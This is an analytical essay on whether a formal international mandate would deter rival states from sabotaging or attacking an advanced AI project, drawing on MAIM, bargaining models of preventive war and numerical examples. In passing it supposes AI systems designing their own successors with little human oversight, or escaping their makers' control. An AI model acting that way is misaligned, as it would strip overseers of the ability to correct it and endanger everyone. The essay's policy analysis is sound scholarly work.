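# Whether legal authorization reduces rivals' incentive to threaten an AI project

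## The proposal, and what a rival weighs before attacking

Governments increasingly treat the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Some strategists expect them to threaten or sabotage a rival's leading AI project if they fear that it will bring dominance or a loss of control. One possible remedy is authorization, a formal decision by an international body that a named AI project may proceed. Scholars of international relations disagree about how far such a decision, or mandate, can restrain a frightened government, and no AI project has yet tested this.

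Suppose an American company, backed by its government, is building a system that it expects to outdo human experts in almost every field. China's leaders have followed the project for two years. Their spies report on it, their cyber units have prepared ways to disrupt it, and their generals know which data centres it runs in. An international body then votes to approve the project by name, and China's leaders must decide whether to shelve their sabotage plans. The vote doesn't change the machines or what Washington could do with them once they work. But an attack would now hit a project that other governments have formally declared acceptable, and those governments might be slower to forgive it. American leaders would face the same question if the project were Chinese.

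A rival here is any state outside the project's control that could sabotage or attack it. In this scenario the rival is China, whose planners are preparing a preventive attack, meaning the use of force, sabotage or cyberattack now to stop another state from becoming more dangerous later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, hits an enemy that is about to strike. A government that attacks a half-built AI system is acting on a forecast that may be wrong. Much of the argument over mandates is about whether a legal act can change that forecast or only give the rival more to lose by acting on it.

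### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the best-known account of why states might attack AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each nuclear power could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

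On their account, a rival has reason for alarm whichever way the project turns out. If it works and its owners stay in control, they may hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that they could impose their will on all other states. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize the pace of military development more than any single weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could field new military technology faster than others could respond, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence.

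If the owners instead lose control of the system, everyone is in danger, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies of the state building it would have cause for grave worry. This matters for mandates because an accident does not depend on anyone's intentions. A government could apply in good faith for a permit for peaceful research, receive it, and still cause a catastrophe.

Both dangers are greatest during what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems design their own successors with little human oversight. It is their main example of a red line, an activity that would justify disruption. The critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either superpower could get decisively ahead, since American and Chinese capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion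 could turn a small lead into an enormous one. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how research might go, with no past case to support it. Two governments reading the same intelligence reports could reasonably disagree about how dangerous a rival's recursion would be.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the means of attack on an escalation ladder. Espionage is the lowest rung, since a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere. Covert sabotage, open cyberattack and physical strikes on data centres follow in that order, and the top rung is broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures for AI policy, describes a similar ladder under the name "Threat of Sabotage" and adds that attacks may not be needed, because states that fear sabotage may police themselves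 and avoid provocative development.

An escalation ladder is useful to both sides. It gives the state under attack a chance to back down before things get worse. It also lets an attacker who does not know which methods will work start with those that take fewer resources.

Despite its name, MAIM differs from MAD in its timing. Nuclear deterrence relies on the promise of retaliation after an attack, whereas in MAIM the rival acts first, as soon as it sees a project as an imminent threat. MAIM therefore does not need a surviving arsenal, and the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can prove who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage preemption and compare it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear development. By the definitions above it is prevention, because the rival fears a capability that does not exist yet.

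Hendrycks and colleagues expect an attack if *any* capable rival sees an unacceptable risk, which makes it harder to protect a project by international vote. A project approved by a hundred votes to one would still be in danger if the lone opponent had good hackers and feared the project enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate attacks. They present MAIM mainly as a description of how states will behave, with advice on keeping the result stable. But the description also carries a moral claim. Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation and colleagues had objected that threatening to sabotage a superintelligence project is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They predict that norms will shift until states can easily justify such disruption at home and abroad. A mandate would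 work against that shift, because the project's owners could answer the accusation that they had acted alone, and the saboteur would have more to explain. That may not matter much to a government that believes its survival is at stake.

By 2026 the idea had spread somewhat beyond the specialist literature. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at human level across a wide range of tasks, would affect US-China competition. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on what a "laggard state", in this scenario the United States, might do. It could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Stokes thinks such cyberattacks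 might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

Data centres have also been attacked openly. According to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026), Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and an attack also hit a commercial data centre in Bahrain. The strikes are evidence that such buildings are within reach and that a state at odds with its neighbours will target them, but they are poor evidence about MAIM, which concerns attacks meant to stop an AI from being built.

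### What would make a project tolerable

Hendrycks and colleagues call on states to separate destabilizing AI projects from acceptable uses, so that a rival has no reason to attack a data centre doing ordinary commercial or scientific work. They look to inspection and other forms of verification to tell the two apart, and they also discuss joint off-switches, which would let more than one state halt a system. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checking where AI chips are located and inspecting data centres partly with AI.

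This sorting may be difficult. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours stopping advanced AI development by international agreement, points out that frontier models improve at many kinds of task at once. A model trained to write software will probably also be better at AI research, and perhaps at attacking a nuclear command system. Developers cannot predict such abilities well even in their own models, and a foreign government has to judge them from a distance. The abilities can also grow after training, as engineers find new ways to use the model.

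A mandate would have the same problem. An international body would approve a project on a certain date, based on a description of it. A year later, the project might be able to do things that neither the applicants nor the body had foreseen, but the approval would be unchanged. A rival that understood this would ask how recent the approval was and what would cause the body to withdraw it, which are questions about inspection.

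In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states might eventually move past the standoff by allowing a "multilaterally supervised" intelligence recursion, overseen by several governments, with an agreement to share the benefits. They also discuss a joint consortium modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together, and the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. They endorse more than international authorization, and a legal mandate would be only one part of what they propose. They repeatedly ask for inspection and never say that a mandate suffices.

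The larger arrangement can be divided into four parts. Permission is the mandate alone, meaning that a competent body has said the project may go ahead. Inspection lets outsiders see what the project is building. Shared control lets outsiders affect what happens, for instance through a key to the off-switch or a vote on the next training run. Shared benefits are a claim on what the project yields, such as money or access to the finished system.

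A project can have any one of these without the others. The body could approve a secret military programme, which would then have only permission. Two superpowers could privately agree to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, without approval from any international body. A company could promise the whole world cheap access to its models while making every decision itself and keeping outsiders out of its facilities.

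Permission, inspection, control and benefits differ greatly from a rival's point of view. From permission, the rival learns what other governments are willing to accept. From inspection, it learns what is in the building, which is much closer to what it wants to know, but inspection alone doesn't let it stop anything. Control gives it some means of doing so. A share of the benefits makes the project's success less bleak for outsiders, provided the owners keep their word once they no longer need anyone's goodwill. It doesn't help against an accident, because a share in a system that has escaped its makers is worth nothing.

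Hendrycks and Khoja write that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. In the minimal form, states watch and threaten one another, and a mandate has no role. In the stable form, a treaty may exist, but the stability comes from inspections backed by the threat of sabotage. They add that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use. A mandate is somewhat more than an assurance because other states have joined in giving it, but it still only defines what a project is permitted to do, and rivals fear what the project would be capable of.

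A remaining problem is how states would get inspection in the first place. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will give states the leverage to demand it. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't threaten to attack when a rival crosses a red line unless it can tell that the line has been crossed, and for that it needs the inspection that the threat was supposed to obtain. MIRI considers threatening other assets instead, but regards this as unprecedented and dangerous. The objection is strong against inspection by threat alone, although ordinary espionage probably weakens it, since states do learn something about each other's laboratories without being let in. It also suggests a use for mandates that has little to do with their legal force, since a government that wants approval for its project might agree to inspection in exchange, without anyone having to threaten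 it.

### No body can grant permission yet

As of December 2026, no international organization is responsible for authorizing AI projects. The nearest candidate is the United Nations, whose Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres wanted member states to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Neither account includes a body that would approve or refuse particular projects. Independent oversight might eventually develop into authorization, but a framework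 that starts with shared standards is still far from that.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI institutions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, describes their tasks as assessing evidence and building agreement across countries. The panel could eventually supply findings for a licensing body to rely on, but it has no power to license anything itself.

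Demand for outside authority has grown, partly from the companies themselves. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that the heads of major AI firms went to the UN in September 2026 and pleaded with it to regulate the technology they were building. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. The chiefs of several competing laboratories backed the idea, though Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help with the details. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed. It also describes the agreement that President Donald Trump reached with top executives in September as mainly self-regulation. An American project that complied with that agreement would have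 its own government's approval, but this is not the relevant kind of authorization, because Washington's approval of an American project gives a rival no new information.

Guterres insisted in Barbados that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world has a seat. Legitimacy here can mean the belief among governments or publics that an actor or decision is rightful and ought to be respected. In the same conversation, allAfrica reports, Guterres said that the institutions of the post-war period, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a few companies and people. These statements can both be true, since a body may have the standing to grant a mandate long before it has the staff, the expertise or the votes. China and the United States each hold a veto in the Security Council, the one UN organ that can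 bind every member on peace and security.

Authorization would also add little under current law, because a permit matters most where the activity is otherwise banned, and no treaty forbids a state to train a very powerful AI model. For authorization to set one project apart, states would first have to agree that projects of a certain size or kind may not proceed without it. That would be a much bigger agreement than a vote on a single data centre, and a rival would either have joined it or conspicuously stayed out.

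### When an attack pays

What a mandate could do for the project in the opening case depends on what the leaders in Beijing are weighing. Four quantities will do for a first approximation. Let *s* be the chance that an attack works. Let *q* be the rival's belief, as a probability, that the project will ruin it if left alone, whether through the owners' dominance or through a loss of control. Let *L* be the size of that loss, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation, the danger of a wider war, sanctions, and the anger of third parties. The rival attacks if

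*s* × *q* × *L* > *C*

The left side is the loss the attack can be expected to avert. It includes both probabilities because an attack averts nothing if it fails or if the project would never have done any harm. The right side is what the rival loses by attacking, whatever the outcome.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities and a real government would argue about every one of them. Suppose that, on a scale where ruin is a loss of 100 to the rival, attacking is a loss of 10. Suppose also that the attack has a 60 per cent chance of working and that the rival puts the probability of ruin at 30 per cent. The attack then averts an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18. This is more than the 10 the rival loses by attacking, so it goes ahead.

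Now suppose the international body approves the project, and that approval adds 3 to the rival's losses from attacking, because more governments will condemn the attack and some will join in sanctions. The comparison becomes 18 against 13, so the rival still attacks, even on the fairly generous assumption that approval raises those losses by nearly a third.

The result is different for a calmer rival whose *q* is 0.2. Attacking averts an expected loss of 12, so the rival attacks when the cost is 10, but holds back when a mandate raises the cost to 13. If *q* is 0.1, the rival wouldn't attack even without a mandate.

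| Rival's belief *q* | Expected loss averted | Cost without mandate | Cost with mandate | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 10 | 13 | Attacks either way |
| 0.2 | 12 | 10 | 13 | Attacks only if there is no mandate |
| 0.1 | 6 | 10 | 13 | Holds back either way |

Rearranging the rule shows that an attack becomes worthwhile once the rival's belief *q* exceeds *C* / (*s* × *L*). This threshold is 10/60, or about 0.167, without authorization and 13/60, or about 0.217, with it. Authorization therefore changes the decision only for a rival whose belief falls between these values, a band five percentage points wide. Governments' beliefs are not that precise, and an outsider could hardly tell which side of the band a given rival was on.

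The band's width is the extra cost divided by *s* × *L*, so it shrinks as the stakes rise and grows as an attack becomes less likely to succeed. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100 and the costs stay the same, the band runs from about 0.017 to 0.022, and a mandate that works through cost alone is almost useless. This is a problem for the proposal, because people who worry about superintelligence usually put the loss very high. If the loss is still 100 but the chance of a successful attack is only 0.3, the band runs from 0.333 to 0.433, and the rival in the first example, with its belief of 0.3, would not have attacked even without a mandate.

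A rival's decision therefore depends heavily on whether sabotage works, and the sources disagree about that. Hendrycks and Khoja regard frontier AI as an easy target for a capable state because the data centres are huge and give off too much heat to hide readily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. MIRI answers that sabotage can damage a project without stopping it, since developers who notice interference with a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. In tabletop exercises, players acting for Washington and Beijing commonly sabotaged and slowed each other's projects, but the essay reports no game in which sabotage stopped AI development. MIRI concedes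 that games with a handful of players are thin evidence, but the argument that sabotage only delays a project doesn't depend on them. If *s* means the chance of preventing the loss for good, 0.6 looks high. A rival might still attack to gain a year or two if it expected to use the time to catch up, but the attack would then avert only part of *L*.

The rule also treats the decision as now or never, although a rival can usually wait for better information. Waiting is sensible if a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, as Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest, but reckless if it would take days or weeks, as their critic David Abecassis fears it might. *L* also varies between states. A country with a strong AI programme can respond to a rival's lead by speeding up, while one with a weak programme has fewer choices. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state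 such as Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Since one attacker is enough to endanger the project, a mandate that reassured only the least worried rival would not make it safe.

A rival's decision also depends on its leaders' temperament. MIRI observes that deep uncertainty can make leaders cautious or lead them to assume the worst, and that nobody can predict which. Cautious leaders will treat the danger of escalation as a large *C*. Leaders who assume the worst will start with a high *q*, so a few points added to *C* will not deter them.

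The rule covers threats as well as attacks, which matters because MAIM is supposed to work mostly through threats. MIRI's conditions for successful deterrence include a credible ability to carry out the threat and a credible will to do so despite the harm to oneself. A threat to sabotage an AI project is therefore believable roughly when the rival would gain more than it lost by carrying it out. A mandate would remove the rival's reason to attack and much of the force of its threats if it reversed the inequality, but would otherwise leave both in place. A rival may still bluff, and the people running a project may be nervous enough to give in. Each rung of the ladder also has its own *s* and its own *C*, so a mandate might deter missile strikes but leave quieter methods as attractive as before.

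So far, authorization has affected only the cost of attacking, *C*. It might also lower the rival's estimate of the chance of ruin, *q*. In the first example, the mandate would have had to raise *C* by more than 8, nearly doubling it, to stop the attack. Persuading the rival that *q* was below one in six, instead of three in ten, would have stopped it with no added cost. With the extra cost of 3, *q* would have had to fall only to just under 0.217. Changing the rival's estimate could therefore strongly affect its decision, but the positions disagree about whether a mandate can do this. Realists think it cannot, because of the commitment problem: a state has no way to bind itself today not to exploit greater power tomorrow. Institutionalists expect approval to work chiefly by raising *C*, and by more than 3, because leaders suffer politically for defying it and other states can use it as a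 common reference point for organizing their response. Those who take the conditional view hold that *q* can fall, but that inspectors or a share in control would have to bring it down.

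## The realist case: states respond to capability, not permission

Realists think states act mainly according to their power and their fear for their survival. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the distribution of power among states and do very little to restrain it. He therefore disagreed with the many Western leaders who hoped to secure peace in Europe after the Cold War by drawing more countries into NATO and the European Community.

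Realists assume that no authority stands above states to protect them, that each state can do the others some harm, that none can be certain what another intends, and that each wants above all to survive. A careful government therefore plans around what others could do to it. Rules count for little in such plans, because the strongest states wrote them to suit themselves and can drop them when they stop being useful. Mearsheimer applied this reasoning to NATO, arguing that Europe stayed peaceful during the Cold War because of the balance between the two superpowers and not, as many people thought, because of the alliance. That balance would have existed without NATO's committees and treaties.

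Suppose the UN Security Council approved an American AI project that worried Beijing. China could have vetoed the approval, so its leaders must already have decided to tolerate the project, perhaps because they doubted its power or had won something in exchange. The vote would only record that decision. If some other body approved the project over China's objections, Chinese leaders would learn only that Washington had enough support to win the vote, which they probably knew already. On the realist view, neither approval would reduce China's incentive to threaten the project. This argument is too simple if Chinese leaders are undecided.

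Mearsheimer also stressed relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that would make it richer if a competitor would gain more, since the competitor could turn the difference into weapons. Even if an approved AI project brought new medicines and faster growth to everyone, a rival could object that the project's owner would gain the most. Mearsheimer concluded that institutions have almost no independent effect on war and peace. Keohane and Martin (1995) disputed this view in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*.

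### Why a state might fight now

War is costly for both sides, so two governments that disagree about an AI project should usually be able to find a bargain that each prefers to fighting. Scepticism about institutions doesn't explain why a rival would attack instead. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that governments may fail to reach a bargain because they hide information from each other and bluff, or because they face the commitment problem.

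In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable every year, such as territory or influence over their neighbours. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or starts a war that settles the matter permanently. Next year the rising state will be stronger and will propose a harsher division, which the declining state will accept because fighting from weakness would be even worse. The rising state might sincerely want to promise moderation today, if only to avoid a war, but the declining state knows that nobody could enforce the promise later.

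The declining state therefore compares what it would get by fighting now with the most it could get by waiting. Let *p₁* be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and *p₂* its chance from next year on. Let *δ* be the value today of receiving 1 next year, and *c* the declining state's cost of war, counted in years' worth of the disputed stake. The declining state attacks, however generous today's offer is, if

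*δ* × *p₂* − *p₁* > *c* × (1 − *δ*)²

Suppose that each year's stake is worth 10 and that a gain next year counts for 90 per cent of the same gain now. The stakes from this year onward are then worth 100 in total. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and an 80 per cent chance next year, and the declining state would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of 100, less 10, which is 60.

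If the declining state waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the entire stake, worth 10. From next year on, the rising state has to give it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 20 per cent of 100, minus 10. That comes to 10, or 9 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 19, and the declining state fights. In the formula, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01.

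Nobody in this example is lying or malicious. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows more generally that bargaining can collapse even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. The collapse results from a large, rapid shift in power. The rising state can make up for a slow shift with a concession each year, but no single year's concession is big enough to make up for a sudden one. An intelligence recursion would be an extreme case, because it could compress decades of ordinary military competition into months.

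A shift in power can provoke a preventive attack even if it doesn't reverse the ranking of the two states. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that even limited changes can set off such an attack, most probably when they cross an important military threshold, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Sabotage of an AI project also differs from the war in Fearon's model because the saboteur only has to stop the balance from shifting, not win the whole dispute. That is a smaller task and normally takes fewer resources.

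### What a permit leaves unchanged

Here, the project's owner is the rising state and the rival is the declining one. A mandate would not change the present balance between them, the balance after the project succeeds, or the weight the rival gives to the future. It could add a political penalty to the rival's losses from attacking now. In the numerical case, that penalty would have to exceed 41, over four times the losses from the war itself, to make waiting the better choice.

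Permission governs the owner's present conduct, but the rival is worried about what the owner will do when it no longer has to obey. The owner might obey every clause of a mandate for years without changing that fear, because its good behavior would be evidence only about a period in which misbehaving would have hurt its own interests.

Hendrycks and Khoja apply this reasoning to superintelligence, doubting that American assurances would comfort Russia. They also observe that cyber commands prepare attacks on competitors' technology even when little is at stake, because that is their job. Legal authorization would therefore be unlikely to end Beijing's preparations, and could at most affect the final order to attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists as a premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment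 if only the United States had superintelligence. If Chinese leaders do expect this, they have little reason to care who approved the project.

An assurance might still be useful if it showed the rival whether the owner was aggressive. But a declaration of peaceful purpose is cheap talk, a statement that insincere speakers can make as easily as sincere ones. An owner who wanted to dominate the world would sign it as willingly as one who didn't. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner is aggressive. If aggressive and restrained owners would both apply for a mandate and both receive it, approval should leave that estimate unchanged. If the authorizing body rejected half of the aggressive applicants and none of the restrained ones, approval would lower the estimate to about 18 per cent. But the body would need a way to tell them apart, which a vote on a written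 application doesn't provide.

A mandate is cheap talk when any owner could get it without giving anything up and could later ignore it without losing anything. Other governments' votes to approve the project can also be uninformative. An ally of the owner may vote yes without examining the project. A government that is far from the project and expects to share in its benefits may also approve it readily. These votes would be more informative if the governments had something to lose by being wrong and had seen enough to judge.

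Making a mandate harder to obtain, for instance by requiring the owner to pay a large sum or give up other programmes first, would probably not convince rivals that the owner is restrained. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why in its study of how the United States could reassure adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which it calls trampling. Sacrifices that an owner makes whatever it does later are a poor test of its intentions, because an aggressive owner has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one, since it also expects to become dominant.

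Suppose, for example, that an owner would lose 10 in a preventive war, and that an aggressive owner values dominance at 50. A restrained owner would give up as much as 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate. If getting a mandate means giving up 8, both will get one, and the rival learns nothing from it. If it means giving up 30, only the aggressive owner will get one, and the rival should be more afraid of a project with a mandate than of one without.

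### Penalties on an owner that has become dominant

A penalty that falls only on an owner that breaks its promise is more promising. In Patell and Guest's model, such a penalty can keep the peace if it is at least as large as the gain from dominance, which is 50 in the example. Aggressive and restrained owners would then both keep the promise, so the rival would not need to know which it faced. A public mandate looks like a way to create such a penalty, because an owner that abused an approved project would break a public commitment.

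A penalty for breaking a promise must still deter the owner's government after AI has shifted power in its favor, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Ordinarily, a government that broke its word would face audience costs both from voters, who would turn against its leaders, and from other states, which would refuse to deal with it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the United States gained by it. Other states can retaliate only in future dealings, which a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need. Similarly, a fine that looks ruinous today could be trivial to a country whose economy had grown enormously thanks to its AI.

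Patell and Guest acknowledge that an owner that tramples others gives up the chance to be a rich, admired country that out-innovates everyone, and that its leaders might care about this. A reputation for restraint can also make assurances more believable. But they think these incentives are probably too weak to make a promise credible by themselves. That seems right if the advantage is as large as they suppose. An owner that was merely stronger than before, and still needed export markets and military bases abroad, would have much more to lose.

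The problem they call type shift is that the owner's intentions can change. Most models of signalling treat a state as having a fixed character, either restrained or aggressive, which the other side tries to discover. But the officials who apply for a mandate may be out of office when the system is finished, and those who stay may want more once the system lets them get it. An American project that took five years would span at least one presidential election. The approving body could therefore judge the current government correctly and still tell the rival little about the one that will control the finished system.

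Patell and Guest calculate that even a rival sure of the owner's restraint today should hold back only if the chance that the owner later turns aggressive is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. This threshold has the same form as the earlier rule for when to attack. If being trampled would be a hundred times worse than war, the rival can accept only a 1 per cent chance, and no government could honestly promise that its successors would be so reliable. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy helps a little because it gives the rival fresh evidence of what the owner wants. A mandate that the body had to renew each year might help in the same way, but only until the owner became strong enough to ignore its expiry.

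Patell and Guest are more hopeful than Hendrycks and Khoja, whom they criticize for not considering that a state could build trust deliberately. Their own suggestions go well beyond permission and include assets held by outsiders and foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared action very hard or impossible. Patell and Guest focus on what the United States could do alone and leave open whether an agreement among several states could support stronger measures. Such an agreement would still face the power shift problem if one member could outgrow all the others.

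### How approval could add to the threat

Realists object that a mandate does too little to prevent an attack, but it could also make one more likely. An approved project might attract government money, export licences for the best chips, and researchers who would hesitate to work on something the world had not accepted. Several allied countries might merge their efforts into it. This support would make the owner stronger once the project succeeded, and would probably help it succeed sooner.

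In the numerical case, each ten-percentage-point increase in the owner's later chance of winning a war makes waiting worse for the rival by 9. Suppose a mandate makes attacking worse for the rival by 3 but, by pooling resources, also raises the owner's later chance by ten points. On balance, the mandate moves the rival 6 closer to attacking. Pooling can also create an easier target. To prevent attacks, the RAND Corporation recommends building "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers" (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*), and a flagship project on one large campus would be none of these.

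An exclusive mandate, which allowed one project and prohibited the rest, would give rivals a stronger incentive to threaten that project. A rival that obeyed would have to give up its own programme, which is its main protection if the authorised project succeeds. Each rival would therefore have to choose between depending on the project's owner, defying the mandate and attacking the project.

A mandate might also alert rivals to the danger, a concern Patell and Guest raise about changing the Pentagon's rules for its most secret weapons programmes. Tighter oversight could reassure adversaries, but it could also lead them to expect AI-derived weapons soon and provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Patell and Guest judge that the benefits probably outweigh this risk, since the change would be only weak evidence of a decisive weapon. The same is probably true of a mandate for a project that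 foreign spies already follow closely.

We can only guess how much pooling would follow from a mandate. The leading American companies already attract vast sums and most of the talent they want, so approval might add little. The authorizing body could also cap the project's computing power as a condition of approval, which would lower the owner's later strength if outsiders could check that the cap held. If the pool included the rival's own scientists and chips, some of the added strength would belong to the rival, but the rival would then have a share in the project, which a mandate alone does not provide.

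### How large the stakes must be

The realist case is strongest when the expected shift in power is very large. The numerical example assumed that the owner's chance of winning a war would rise from 30 to 80 per cent. The table varies the 80 per cent figure and keeps everything else the same.

| Owner's later chance of winning a war | Rival's value of fighting now | Rival's best value of waiting | Penalty on attacking that would keep the peace |
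|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 19 | More than 41 |
| 60% | 60 | 37 | More than 23 |
| 40% | 60 | 55 | More than 5 |
| 34% | 60 | 60.4 | None needed |

When the later chance is 40 per cent, a moderate political penalty is enough to deter an attack. A mandate that made other governments angrier about an attack could then matter a good deal, even if it changed no one's mind about the owner's intentions. Its effect therefore depends largely on how much the balance between great powers would shift because of advanced AI.

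Fearon, whose model makes the realist case precise, doubts that the shift would be large. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it can deter invasion by a far richer and better-armed opponent. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Even spectacular growth from AGI would not let its owner conquer a state like that.

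The owner could escape this condition only with a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even with only a thousand steps, each independent and 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37 per cent. The defender could make a first strike harder by adding decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. It could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

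Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts this, and neither side can test its view. Fearon's argument seems stronger where the defender has time to respond, because there are many countermeasures and they mostly use existing technology. Very fast recursive self-improvement would leave less time for them, but the attacker would also need time to turn its AI's designs into factories, weapons and trained forces.

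A rival that accepted Fearon's argument would still have reason to fear better targeting and cyberattacks, which could decide a fight over less vital territory. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Losing such a fight would be serious, but far less so than the national extinction that makes political penalties irrelevant. The argument applies only to states with secure nuclear forces, so it offers no reassurance to a country such as Iran. Fearon also takes no position on AI systems that become a threat in their own right, so the argument does not reduce the fear of an accident.

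Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that militaries adapt to one another under pressure, so even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy victories in a major war. It concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely, provided that policymakers accept this reasoning.

The editors of Kreps and colleagues point out that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. In a series of RAND exercises, participants advised the American government on its response to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who believed in a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action. An exercise is far from a real crisis, but one would expect this pattern if beliefs about capability drive the decision.

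In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper that RAND later published in revised form, Burdette and Demelash try to identify when such beliefs would lead to war. Their framework, as Clark quotes it, has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the available forms of attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, states that are behind have time to catch up and less reason to attack.

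Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think leaders would be tempted to gamble if they believed that the shift would be irreversible, that it would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that they could stop it by force without starting a general war. Few governments are likely to believe all of this at once. Patell and Guest similarly argue that trampling requires that a decisive advantage be possible, that the United States be on course to get one, and that it want to use one in this way. A rival that gave each condition an even chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the danger at one in eight. A rival might also expect to catch up later, in which case assurances would have to hold only until then.

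Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The more likely attacker would therefore be a country that already had AGI and wanted to stop a second country from getting it, and the mandate would have to protect the second country's project. But a state that already has AGI may be the one best able to ignore other governments' disapproval. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is less likely from a rival that is behind, as China is in the opening case, so a mandate may have less to prevent.

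These estimates affect how much assurances can achieve. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) assesses the dangers very differently from Hendrycks and colleagues, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A government that shared Mazarr's assessment would not think its survival was in question, so it would have more reason to listen to the rest of the world.

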